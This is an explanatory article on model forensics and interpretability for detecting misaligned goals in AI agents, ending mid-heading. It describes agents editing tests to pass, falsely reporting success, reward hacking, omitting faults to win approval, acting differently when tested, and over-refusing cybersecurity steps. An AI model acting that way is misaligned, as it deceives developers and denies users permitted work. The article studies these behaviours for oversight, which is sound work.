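# Inspecting and comparing the internal states and past reasoning of AI agents, and whether this can reveal misaligned goals

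## What is there to inspect in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and continue over many steps. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. Because an agent is a computer program, its owner can copy it, keep its written reasoning, read out the numbers it computes at a given moment and run it again from the same point. AI safety researchers use these abilities to look for misaligned goals, which are outcomes that an agent steers towards across varied situations but that its developers did not intend.

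Most of this research falls under interpretability or model forensics. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. Model forensics is a newer term for investigating why a model took a particular bad action, mainly by using written reasoning and reruns. Both use the same materials, which a small invented example can illustrate.

### An agent edits a test

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The program that calculates the delivery charge mistakenly waives it only above £50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 pays £4.99. A test, a short piece of code that runs the program and compares its answer with the right one, fails on this case. A developer tells an agent to make the test pass.

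The agent runs the tests, and the delivery test fails because it expected 0 and received 4.99. The agent opens the program and finds an old comment, "free delivery over £50". It writes in its reasoning that the test and the program disagree and that it will change the test to match. Then it changes the expected value in the test from 0 to 4.99, leaving the bug in the program. It runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. Before stopping, it adds a note to a file that it will load next time, saying that the delivery test was out of date.

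*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides an AI agent into a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and returns a continuation. The harness, which is ordinary code around the model, takes all the actions. At step *t*, the model receives the list of available tools *T* and the history so far *H*ₜ, and returns a response *r*ₜ = LLM(*T*, *H*ₜ). The harness runs any tool calls in the response, collects the output *o*ₜ, and adds both the response and the output to the history, so *H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ‖ *r*ₜ ‖ *o*ₜ, where ‖ means "followed by". The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

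The model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the whole history with every request. So when the agent in the example changed the test, the model had access to the earlier failure only because the harness had included the failure message in its input.

### What lasts and what vanishes

| What there is to inspect | In the delivery-charge run | After the run |
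|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model responds to any input | Identical at every step | Persist until the developer deletes or retrains the model |
| Activations: the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input | Differ as the model processes the failure message, the comment and its own reasoning | Vanish unless someone saves them |
| Text in view, or context | Instructions, opened files, test results and the model's earlier output | Survives only if the harness saves it |
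| Chain of thought: the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers | The line about bringing the test into line | Survives if the provider releases it and the harness saves it |
| Tool calls | Running the tests, opening the program, changing the expected value | The log may vanish, but the altered test file remains |
| Memory files | The note that the test was out of date | Persist and enter the text of later runs |

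The weights come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests. The training environment gives the agent a copy of some software and a description of a fault, then rewards it if hidden tests pass at the end.

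A tendency that training has produced must therefore be stored in the weights in some form, though it is harder to say what would make an internal state a goal. Unintended tendencies can also come from outside the weights. The note in the example's memory file is wrong, and it could lead the agent to distrust the shop's other tests next week without any change to the weights.

Activations are the shortest-lived item in the table but the easiest to recover. Anyone with the weights and the exact text can recompute them by running the text through the model again, though rounding may differ slightly between machines. Providers also temporarily store some of the results to save money. Bolin explains that Codex builds each new prompt as an exact extension of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier work.

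An AI provider may never give developers a model's full written reasoning. Codex receives the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so the shop's developer could save every message and still have no readable copy of the full reasoning. When the history of a long run passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. A log that holds only the latest history will therefore lack the text on which the agent acted earlier.

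Sometimes nobody keeps the log. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that added measurement code to a genomics program. It made 50 tool calls, and the output of 49 existed only in a transcript that disappeared when the session ended.

An agent's *mind state* is everything that determines the probabilities of its possible next steps at a given moment: its weights, activations, current text and stored memory. Its *thought history* is the saved record of its past reasoning, together with any saved or recomputed activations that go with it. Neither term implies that the agent is conscious. A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same mind state can lead an agent to edit a test on one occasion and repair the program on another.

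### Record, search, compare, rerun

To find a bug, programmers keep logs, search them, compare versions of the program and rerun it under different conditions. All four methods also work on AI agents.

A run has to be recorded before it can be inspected. A usable record of the delivery-charge run would include the transcript (the instructions, written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies), the exact version of the model, the memory file, and a copy of the shop's files from before the agent touched them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about how to investigate such incidents, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum.

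With records of many runs, the developer can search for other cases. A simple script can find every run in which an agent altered a test file. To find runs in which the reasoning mentions adjusting a test to suit the program, the developer usually needs a second language model to read the reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried both approaches on coding agents, and added held-out tests, which the agent never sees. The language model was highly effective as a judge in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests improved on it very little.

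The developer of the model could compare its versions from before and after reinforcement learning by giving both the same failing test. If only the later version edits the test, the developer has reason to suspect that reinforcement learning caused the behavior. The developer could also compare the activations from just before the edit with those from a run in which the agent repaired the program.

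Rerunning means going back to a saved point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. Here the obvious change is to reword the comment to "free delivery at £50 or more", then run the agent a hundred times with each wording and count the edits. A single run of each would prove little, because the agent's behaviour varies by chance. Codex, for example, already supports part of this. It stores conversations in a database, and users can resume, fork or roll them back, according to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026). Restoring the conversation does not restore the shop's files, though, and an exact repeat may be impossible if the agent has dealt with a live outside service.

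How much a person can inspect depends on their access to the model. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights and activations. A company that pays to use a model over the internet has black-box access, so it can search transcripts and rerun conversations but cannot look at activations or turn them into words. The model's developer has white-box access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

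### Three explanations of one edit

The record of the example settles what the agent did. It leaves open at least three accounts of why.

The edit may have been a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "mistake" for cases where an AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would have consequences the developer did not intend. The comment in the program suggests that exactly £50 should not qualify, so an agent that trusted the comment would conclude that the test was wrong.

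Editing the tests may instead have been reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to earn a high reward without completing the intended task. If editing tests sometimes earned reward in training, then training strengthened that behaviour, just as it would have strengthened an honest repair. On this explanation, the agent edits tests out of habit when one fails, and it needs no further aim.

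The last possibility is that the agent has a misaligned goal, perhaps to get people to accept its work whether or not the work is sound. Such an agent would edit a test in one task, leave a fault out of a report in another, and choose the more lenient of two reviewers in a third. A goal like this can develop even when the scoring in training is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of systems trained with correct scoring that competently pursued the wrong goal in new situations.

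The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The Google DeepMind paper defines misalignment as any case where the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, and it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. Under that definition, a habit of editing tests could qualify as misalignment, but it would not be a misaligned goal in the sense used here, which requires steering towards an outcome across varied situations.

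Such an edit is realistic. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of these tasks, built from real software projects. On a related set, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 per cent of their cheating by changing the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. Those models date from 2025, but it is not clear that newer ones have stopped cheating. In Gui's experiments with 2026 models, nearly every model searched for the answer to a hard problem in places where it might have leaked. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut", which is plausible, but he worked from saved transcripts and could not see how developers had trained the models.

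Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the reduction does not show which account of the cheating is correct. On a set of simpler tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent by telling it, among other things, to stop and point out any flawed test. The instructions may have cleared up confusion about what the user wanted. GPT-5 might also have a habit of gaming tests that it drops when told to, or it might aim at approval and so have every reason to obey an explicit order. OpenAI's o3, given the same strict wording, still cheated in 33 per cent of cases.

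Better scoring does not close the gap either. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the difference between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on tests it cannot. The shop's agent would show such a difference, since a hidden test of a £50 order would fail. So would an agent that had simply written a poor program. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, makes the point with a toy task in which an agent must check six orders against delivery records and sees a score for the share it has marked complete. In three scripted episodes the visible score is 1.0 and the true score 0.5:

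- The agent records all six orders honestly but gets three of them wrong.
- The agent checks three orders and marks all six as complete.
- The agent checks three orders and removes the other three from the list.

Kezendirane separates these by undoing any manipulation in the final state and recomputing the score. The honest failure keeps its score of 1.0, and the other two drop to 0.5. This is about as much as behaviour alone can show, and it shows only that an action inflated the score. Such labels "cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion", according to the paper.

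The developer's next step depends on the answer. If the agent was confused, a clearer comment or a rule that blocks edits to test files may be enough. If the edit served a goal the agent had, the agent could look for a way round the rule. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for this reason that developers should investigate motives before choosing a remedy, and lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more benign explanations. In one, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's general ability at mathematics, and often cheated by tailoring the prompt to the practice problems it had been given. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that the original behaviour was poor judgement. That may be right, but the question could also have led the model to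 infer that somebody was checking.

This last possibility is related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is probably testing it. An agent that thought the shop was an artificial exercise might treat the test file as part of a puzzle. Its edit would then be poor evidence of how it behaves when real customers pay the charge.

The same outward behaviour may also have different causes in different models. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined six situations in which agents behave badly. It looked for possible explanations in the chain of thought, then tested them by altering the situation. It concluded that reward hacking is strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones. There was no independent record of the models' true motives to check this against, so the paper relied on agreement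 between separate experiments.

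## What would count as finding a goal inside an agent?

A list of what the agent believed and wanted when it changed the test would make it much easier for the shop's developer to tell whether the cause was a mistake, a habit or a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposed thought logging, in which researchers would build systems to produce such lists. A logging system would take in facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and record the AI's beliefs, goals and similar states over time.

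### A log of beliefs and goals

Each entry in a thought log combines a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "the test is out of date", with an attitude to it, such as believing it or aiming to make it true. Chalmers gives four example entries for a chess program, paraphrased in the first column below. The other two columns contain invented entries in the same format for the delivery test, one column for an agent that is mistaken and one for an agent that wants approval.

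| Entry | Chess program | Mistaken agent | Agent that seeks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win this game | Make the test follow the shop's policy | Get the developer to accept the work |
| Judgement | Moving the queen to f8 will win (probability 0.8) | The test contradicts the policy (0.8) | The developer will accept the work if every test passes (0.8) |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 | Change the expected value | Change the expected value |
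| Action | Moves the queen to f8 | Changes the expected value | Changes the expected value |

Chalmers suggests two additions. Reason logging would link each entry to the earlier entries that helped produce it, so the developer could trace the edit back to a judgement about the policy or one about her own reaction. Mechanism logging would record which internal parts of the system produced each entry. He knew of no broad and reliable technique for any of this in 2025 and expected the work to take decades. To avoid arguments about whether an AI has a mind, he allows a thin sense of "goal" in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

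Many interpretability tools detect concepts, which aren't enough to identify a goal. Chalmers points out that if a tool finds "kill" and "humans" active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that has just read a rule against violence might well activate both concepts. Even detecting the whole proposition wouldn't show the model's attitude toward it, since "humans will die" could be a goal, a prediction, a fear or an assumption made for the sake of argument. The shop's developer would have the same problem if a tool found "change" and "test" active just before the edit, because an agent recalling an instruction to leave the tests alone could activate them too.

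Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional attitudes, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. A complete log of dispositional attitudes may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One of his solutions is to log only occurrent attitudes.

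That shortens the log, but the log can then miss a goal that no situation has yet triggered. Suppose the shop's agent has a disposition to seek approval that becomes active only when a person is going to review its work. During a month of unattended maintenance, the disposition would remain in the weights, but the agent would have no active goal of winning approval, so a perfectly accurate log would not record one. Chalmers also suggests searching a system for attitudes that meet a given criterion. That would work better here, but the researcher would have to know what to search for and how to trigger it.

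### Information and use

To write an entry in the log, a researcher has to decide what an internal state represents. According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of representation rely on information, use or both. On the information test, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle comes into view, so they carry information about edges. On the use test, a state represents something if it drives later processing and behaviour directed at that thing. If strengthening a state makes a model seek out cats, the state probably has something to do with cats.

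A language model that plays the board game Othello passes both tests. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how researchers trained it on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations, to read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Chalmers adds that when researchers altered the activations so that a black disc read as white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The model therefore has something like a belief about the board.

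The information test is harder to apply to goals. Researchers could train the Othello probes because they knew what was on every square. Nobody has a list of a model's true goals to train a probe on, and Chalmers does not see an obvious way to extend probing to goals without one. Correlations are also easy to misread. Suppose some state in the shop's agent is strong whenever a person is going to review the work. That state could represent a goal of winning approval, or just the fact that someone will review the work.

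The use test is more informative. Chalmers cites the principle that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. A researcher could strengthen the suspect state and check whether the agent takes more steps towards approval, perhaps editing a test in one task and flattering the reviewer in another. If the state instead represents a rule against chasing approval, the agent should take fewer such steps. But as the principle's mention of beliefs implies, an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, and a change in either can produce the same change in behaviour.

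### The coin and the end of the level

Two goals can also produce the same behaviour throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that just goes right would score equally well on every training level.

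Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

Counting coins could have hidden this, because anything that keeps heading right will run into many coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. On one level the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

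Another possible explanation was that the agent was heading for the wall, where it had always found the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, as an agent that simply goes right would do.

The agent's network included an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which guided the actor's training by estimating future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall, and wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

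The ambiguity came from the training levels, and small changes to them largely removed it. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved results by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent could then follow the coin anywhere. This remedy depends on knowing which goals the training does not distinguish. For an agent that writes software, many outcomes coincide with passing the tests, and its developers are unlikely to think of them all.

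### A maze and a box puzzle

The evidence about CoinRun came mostly from behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a related network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze.

When the cheese was elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged and tried to predict the choice from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the network has several goals and that the context, especially how near the cheese looks, affects which one it pursues. Their predictions were moderately better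 than always guessing "cheese", so their account of when each goal takes over is incomplete.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. In 11 of them, the position of the high values tracked the position of the cheese, so these channels passed the information test. To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the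 researchers did not find.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but the channels could equally represent a belief about where the cheese is. An agent that wanted cheese would change course if it were misled about the cheese's position, and editing the channels may mislead it in this way. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the activations often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese. When the researchers inserted activations from a maze where the cheese lay far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese. The channels apparently track the cheese whether or not the agent pursues it, so something else in the network must determine whether the agent goes to it.

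Research on the puzzle game Sokoban has found plans rather than goals. The player has to push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without any built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They got the correct answers by watching the rest of the game. Goals are so hard to probe for because they lack known answers like these.

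The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added patterns from the probes to the activations to cancel the short route and suggest the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials. The researchers count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is the weakest, since it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaced an unworkable route with a better one.

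Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network without using probes and found 59 channels that held the planned moves directly. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. They could not work out what 21 of those 37 did.

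In both studies the plans are good evidence of what the player is about to do, which would already be useful to someone monitoring an agent, but they are weaker evidence of why. If covering the last target always ends the level, a planned push towards a target is equally consistent with an agent that aims to cover the targets and one that aims to end the level. The network's activations also line up with the board square by square, which gave the researchers an advantage they would lack with a language model.

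### One system, many interpretations

Better tools may not remove this kind of ambiguity. Chalmers recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson had imagined an interpreter who knows only how a person behaves. AI researchers are closer to Lewis's interpreter, because they can have nearly all the facts about a model's computation.

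*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that the facts may still not settle what an agent believes and wants. On the view that a system's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make best sense of it, several incompatible interpretations may do equally well. The agent that edited the test might trust the comment and want a correct program, or distrust the comment and want approval. If nothing about the agent favours either interpretation, a thought log will reflect choices its designers made beforehand. The abstract suggests either giving up this view of beliefs and desires or finding constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

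A developer may not need a unique interpretation, though. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on inferring rewards from behaviour. Some descriptions of a goal differ only in their numbers. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, so the developer can ignore the difference. Other descriptions differ in what the agent would do, but only in situations that nobody has observed. A new test can separate these, as the permeable wall did, but this is hard when the situation is unsafe to try, such as giving an agent control of a power station.

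Langosco and colleagues also express the comparison as a formula. Let *τ* be the record of an agent's moves, *p*(*τ* | *R*) the probability that an agent pursuing goal *R* would produce that record, and *η*(*R*) the plausibility of *R* beforehand. The plausibility of *R* given the record is then

*η*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*).

Adding up the right-hand side over every possible goal gives the probability of the record if the agent has some goal. The researchers compared this with its probability if the agent is just following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a path and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The interpreter chooses *η*(*R*), the list of possible goals and their initial plausibility. The researchers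 concede that a useful list is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger settings.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers need to observe behaviour across varied contexts to interpret internal evidence. For example, an agent might believe something or merely accept it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. The shop's agent might act on the comment because it believes it or because checking would take too long. Either state would lead to the edit, and a probe for "true" might not distinguish them. Beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while acceptance varies with the stakes. The developer could therefore tell the agent that a wrong charge would cost the shop thousands of pounds, and see whether it checks.

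Friedman and Duede also show how one internal finding can support opposite conclusions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find the planned last word inside the model before it appears, along with another rhyme that also influences the line. Williams, whose analysis they discuss, took the second word's influence as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback when they commit to a plan.

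Goldstein and Levinstein, however, point out that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, while researchers have perfect access to the models' internals. Mini and colleagues looked inside their network because a model can appear aligned and then pursue an unintended goal once it is in use. These are good reasons to look inside, but researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean. Even in a small Sokoban network, investigators could not explain 21 of the channels.

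The two sides are closer than they first appear. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, and raise the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and find the evidence for such dispositions in language models inconclusive.

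### What a goal claim has to predict

Both sides could accept a working standard that a claim about an agent's goal must predict what the agent does in new situations where rival explanations predict something different. Testing the CoinRun agent on a thousand more levels with the coin at the far right would not have shown that it wanted the coin. The claim must also predict behaviour better than a crude alternative, such as the script that just moves right. If the claim rests on an internal state, it should also predict how the agent's behaviour will change when someone strengthens or removes that state.

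For the shop's agent, the three explanations of the edit lead to different predictions:

| New situation | The edit was a mistake | Editing tests is a habit | The agent seeks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment correctly says "free delivery at £50 or more" | Repairs the program | Edits the test | Does whatever it expects the developer to accept |
| The developer will reject any change to a test | Reports that the test and the comment conflict | Often edits the test anyway | Leaves the test alone and makes the program return 0 for the tested order only |
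| There are no tests, and a reviewer will read the agent's report | Mentions the faults it knows about | Mentions the faults it knows about | Leaves out faults that the reviewer is unlikely to notice |

The situation without tests is the most informative, because a habit of editing tests cannot affect what the agent does there. If the agent leaves faults out of its reports, the single assumption that it has the goal would have predicted all the results. A sceptic could always explain the omissions as a second habit, and add a third after the next unexpected result, but only after the fact. If the agent reports its faults candidly, the developer should drop or narrow the claim.

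A developer can reasonably limit a claim about a goal to certain conditions, since the maze network's pursuit of cheese depended on how close the cheese was. For example, they could claim that the agent seeks acceptance when it expects a person to review its work, as long as they state the condition before running the next test and the claim still covers many kinds of work.

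## How is an agent's thought history recorded and searched?

The developer has to look at what the shop's agent did in other kinds of work to learn whether it seeks acceptance or merely edits tests. This requires records complete enough to explain the agent's choices. The records must also be searchable, because nobody has time to read thousands of runs.

### What a useful record holds

The record should preserve exactly what the model received at each step. The conversation a user sees on screen leaves out much of this, including the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the descriptions of the tools and any memory file that the harness loaded. Since each input usually extends the last, the harness can save just the additions, plus a full copy whenever it shortens the history. The record also needs:

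- the model's full output at each step, including its written reasoning and tool calls
- everything the tools returned, including error messages
- the exact version of the model and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words
- the contents of memory files before and after the run
- the same items for every sub-agent, meaning any further agent to which the main agent hands part of the task

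Details in a log that seem unimportant can turn out to matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. The test produced error messages containing a file path with the word "benchmark", which gave models evidence that they were being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, and they could not have noticed it in logs that left out tool results.

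Sub-agents can account for most of the text in a run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters of English. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and they accounted for 89 per cent of the tokens. The harness also shortened the main agent's history eight times.

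### The cost of keeping activations

A developer with white-box access could save the activations as well, but they take up far more space than text. Take a model with 80 layers, the successive stages of its computation, that produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token and stores each number in 2 bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

1,310,720 bytes × 200,000 tokens ≈ 262 GB for a run of 200,000 tokens

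The text of the same run takes about 0.8 MB. If activations take the same space per token in the 13-million-token research run, they would fill about 17 terabytes, not counting the other numbers that a model computes inside each layer.

Developers therefore normally store the text and recompute activations when they need them. Recomputing is faster than the original run because the model can process many tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. Developers can also save a selection, such as one layer of the 200,000-token run (3.3 GB) or the output of a single probe (0.4 MB, at one 2-byte number per token).

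Recomputed activations can have small rounding differences because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the chip and on how many requests the server handles together. These differences are usually harmless, but they matter more in models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny change can send a token to a different sub-network. The differences are also larger if the provider ran the agent on a compressed copy of the model and the researcher uses the full version.

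An incomplete record causes worse errors. The same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way, so a careful harness saves the tokens themselves. If the harness shortened the history during the run, the developer must recompute each step from the input the model had at that step, because a transcript assembled afterwards would include text it did not have. No one can recompute these steps if the developer has deleted the old weights.

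### A search in Docent

Docent is a tool for searching agent transcripts from the AI research organisation Transluce. The user describes what to look for, and a coding agent turns the description into a short program that carries out the search. If the shop's developer had 2,000 saved runs and wanted to know how often the agent overstated its work, the search would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the question in ordinary words.
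2. A database query selects runs by recorded facts, such as the date or the model. This step uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time.
3. The developer and the coding agent turn the question into a rubric, which is a set of instructions on what counts, what doesn't and how to decide borderline cases.
4. A language model, called the judge, reads each selected transcript separately and applies the rubric. For 100 transcripts, Docent makes 100 calls to the judge.
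5. The judge returns "match" or "no match" and an explanation with links to the passages it relied on, as Transluce's *Search and clustering* describes.
6. A further call to a language model takes all the explanations together and sorts them into clusters, perhaps "claimed to have run tests it had not run" and "left out an error".
7. The developer opens the linked passages, looks for wrong verdicts and revises the rubric. Docent reuses the results of any step that hasn't changed.

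The same steps can also show where one coding model does worse than another.

Users can set Docent to approve the judge's work automatically and write a report, so a search can reach a conclusion without anyone reading a transcript. The report's links let the developer check it, but Transluce notes that each step can cite only the material passed directly to it. If the clustering step received only the judge's explanations, its links lead to those explanations, and the developer has to trace them back to what the agent did.

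### Discussing deception and deceiving

The rubric's wording matters so much because judges tend to read it literally. Transluce warns that they respond to particular phrasing in ways the user did not intend, and that concepts such as cheating are easy to recognise but hard to describe. Suppose the shop's developer first asks, "Does this transcript involve deception?" She then tries a narrower rubric: "Did the agent tell the user something that contradicted evidence it had already seen? Ignore deception that it only described, or considered and rejected." The table gives plausible verdicts on four invented runs.

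| What happens in the run | Vague rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a filter for emails that deceive customers | Match | No match |
| The agent considers reporting a failed test as passed, then reports the failure | Match | No match |
| The agent repeats an instruction never to mislead customers | Match | No match |
| The agent reads a failed test result and tells the user that the test passed | No match | Match |

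The count drops from three to one. More seriously, the first search, which used the vague rubric, missed the only real case, in which nobody mentioned deception. All three of its results were false alarms, so deleting them would have left the developer with no cases.

Models often consider options that they don't take, which is a common cause of false alarms in searches of their written reasoning. To address this, *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a judge with instructions to distinguish exploratory reasoning from conclusions. The judge also may not make claims about the model's internal processes, since written reasoning may not name what drove the behaviour.

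### Scanners in Inspect Scout

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a similar tool called Inspect Scout with the software developer Meridian Labs. Its basic unit is the scanner, a function that takes a transcript or part of one and returns a value, such as yes or no, a category or a count. Some scanners match patterns of text, such as the error "command not found". Others ask a language model a question about the transcript. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs of evaluation awareness. According to its *Running Scout Scans*, the AI testing organisation METR also runs Scout scanners for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

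Dubois and colleagues illustrate the process with 1,247 transcripts from cybersecurity tasks. Scores were lower than they expected, so they read some of the transcripts and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". They then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed clear refusals because agents refused in many other ways.

Their next scanner used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal without any attempt. They gave the model whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt.

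Scout's method of validation is to compare a scanner's answers with a person's. The user labels a sample of transcripts, and Scout then calculates several scores, which Meridian Labs' *Workflow* defines:

- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour.
- Recall is the share of transcripts containing the behaviour that the scanner flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
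- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of innocent transcripts that the scanner correctly leaves alone.

Balanced accuracy is useful when the behaviour is rare. If 2 per cent of runs contain deception, a scanner that never flags anything is right 98 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent.

On 400 transcripts, the refusal scanner detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 and chose the right category 99 per cent of the time. But refusals are unusually easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the labels. For judgements that people disagree on, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who have not seen the scanner's answers.

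By default, Scout removes system messages from a transcript before showing it to the judge, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. This could mislead the shop's developer. If the rule against editing tests was in the system message, the judge would get a transcript that includes the edit but not the rule.

### A query for signs of a misaligned goal

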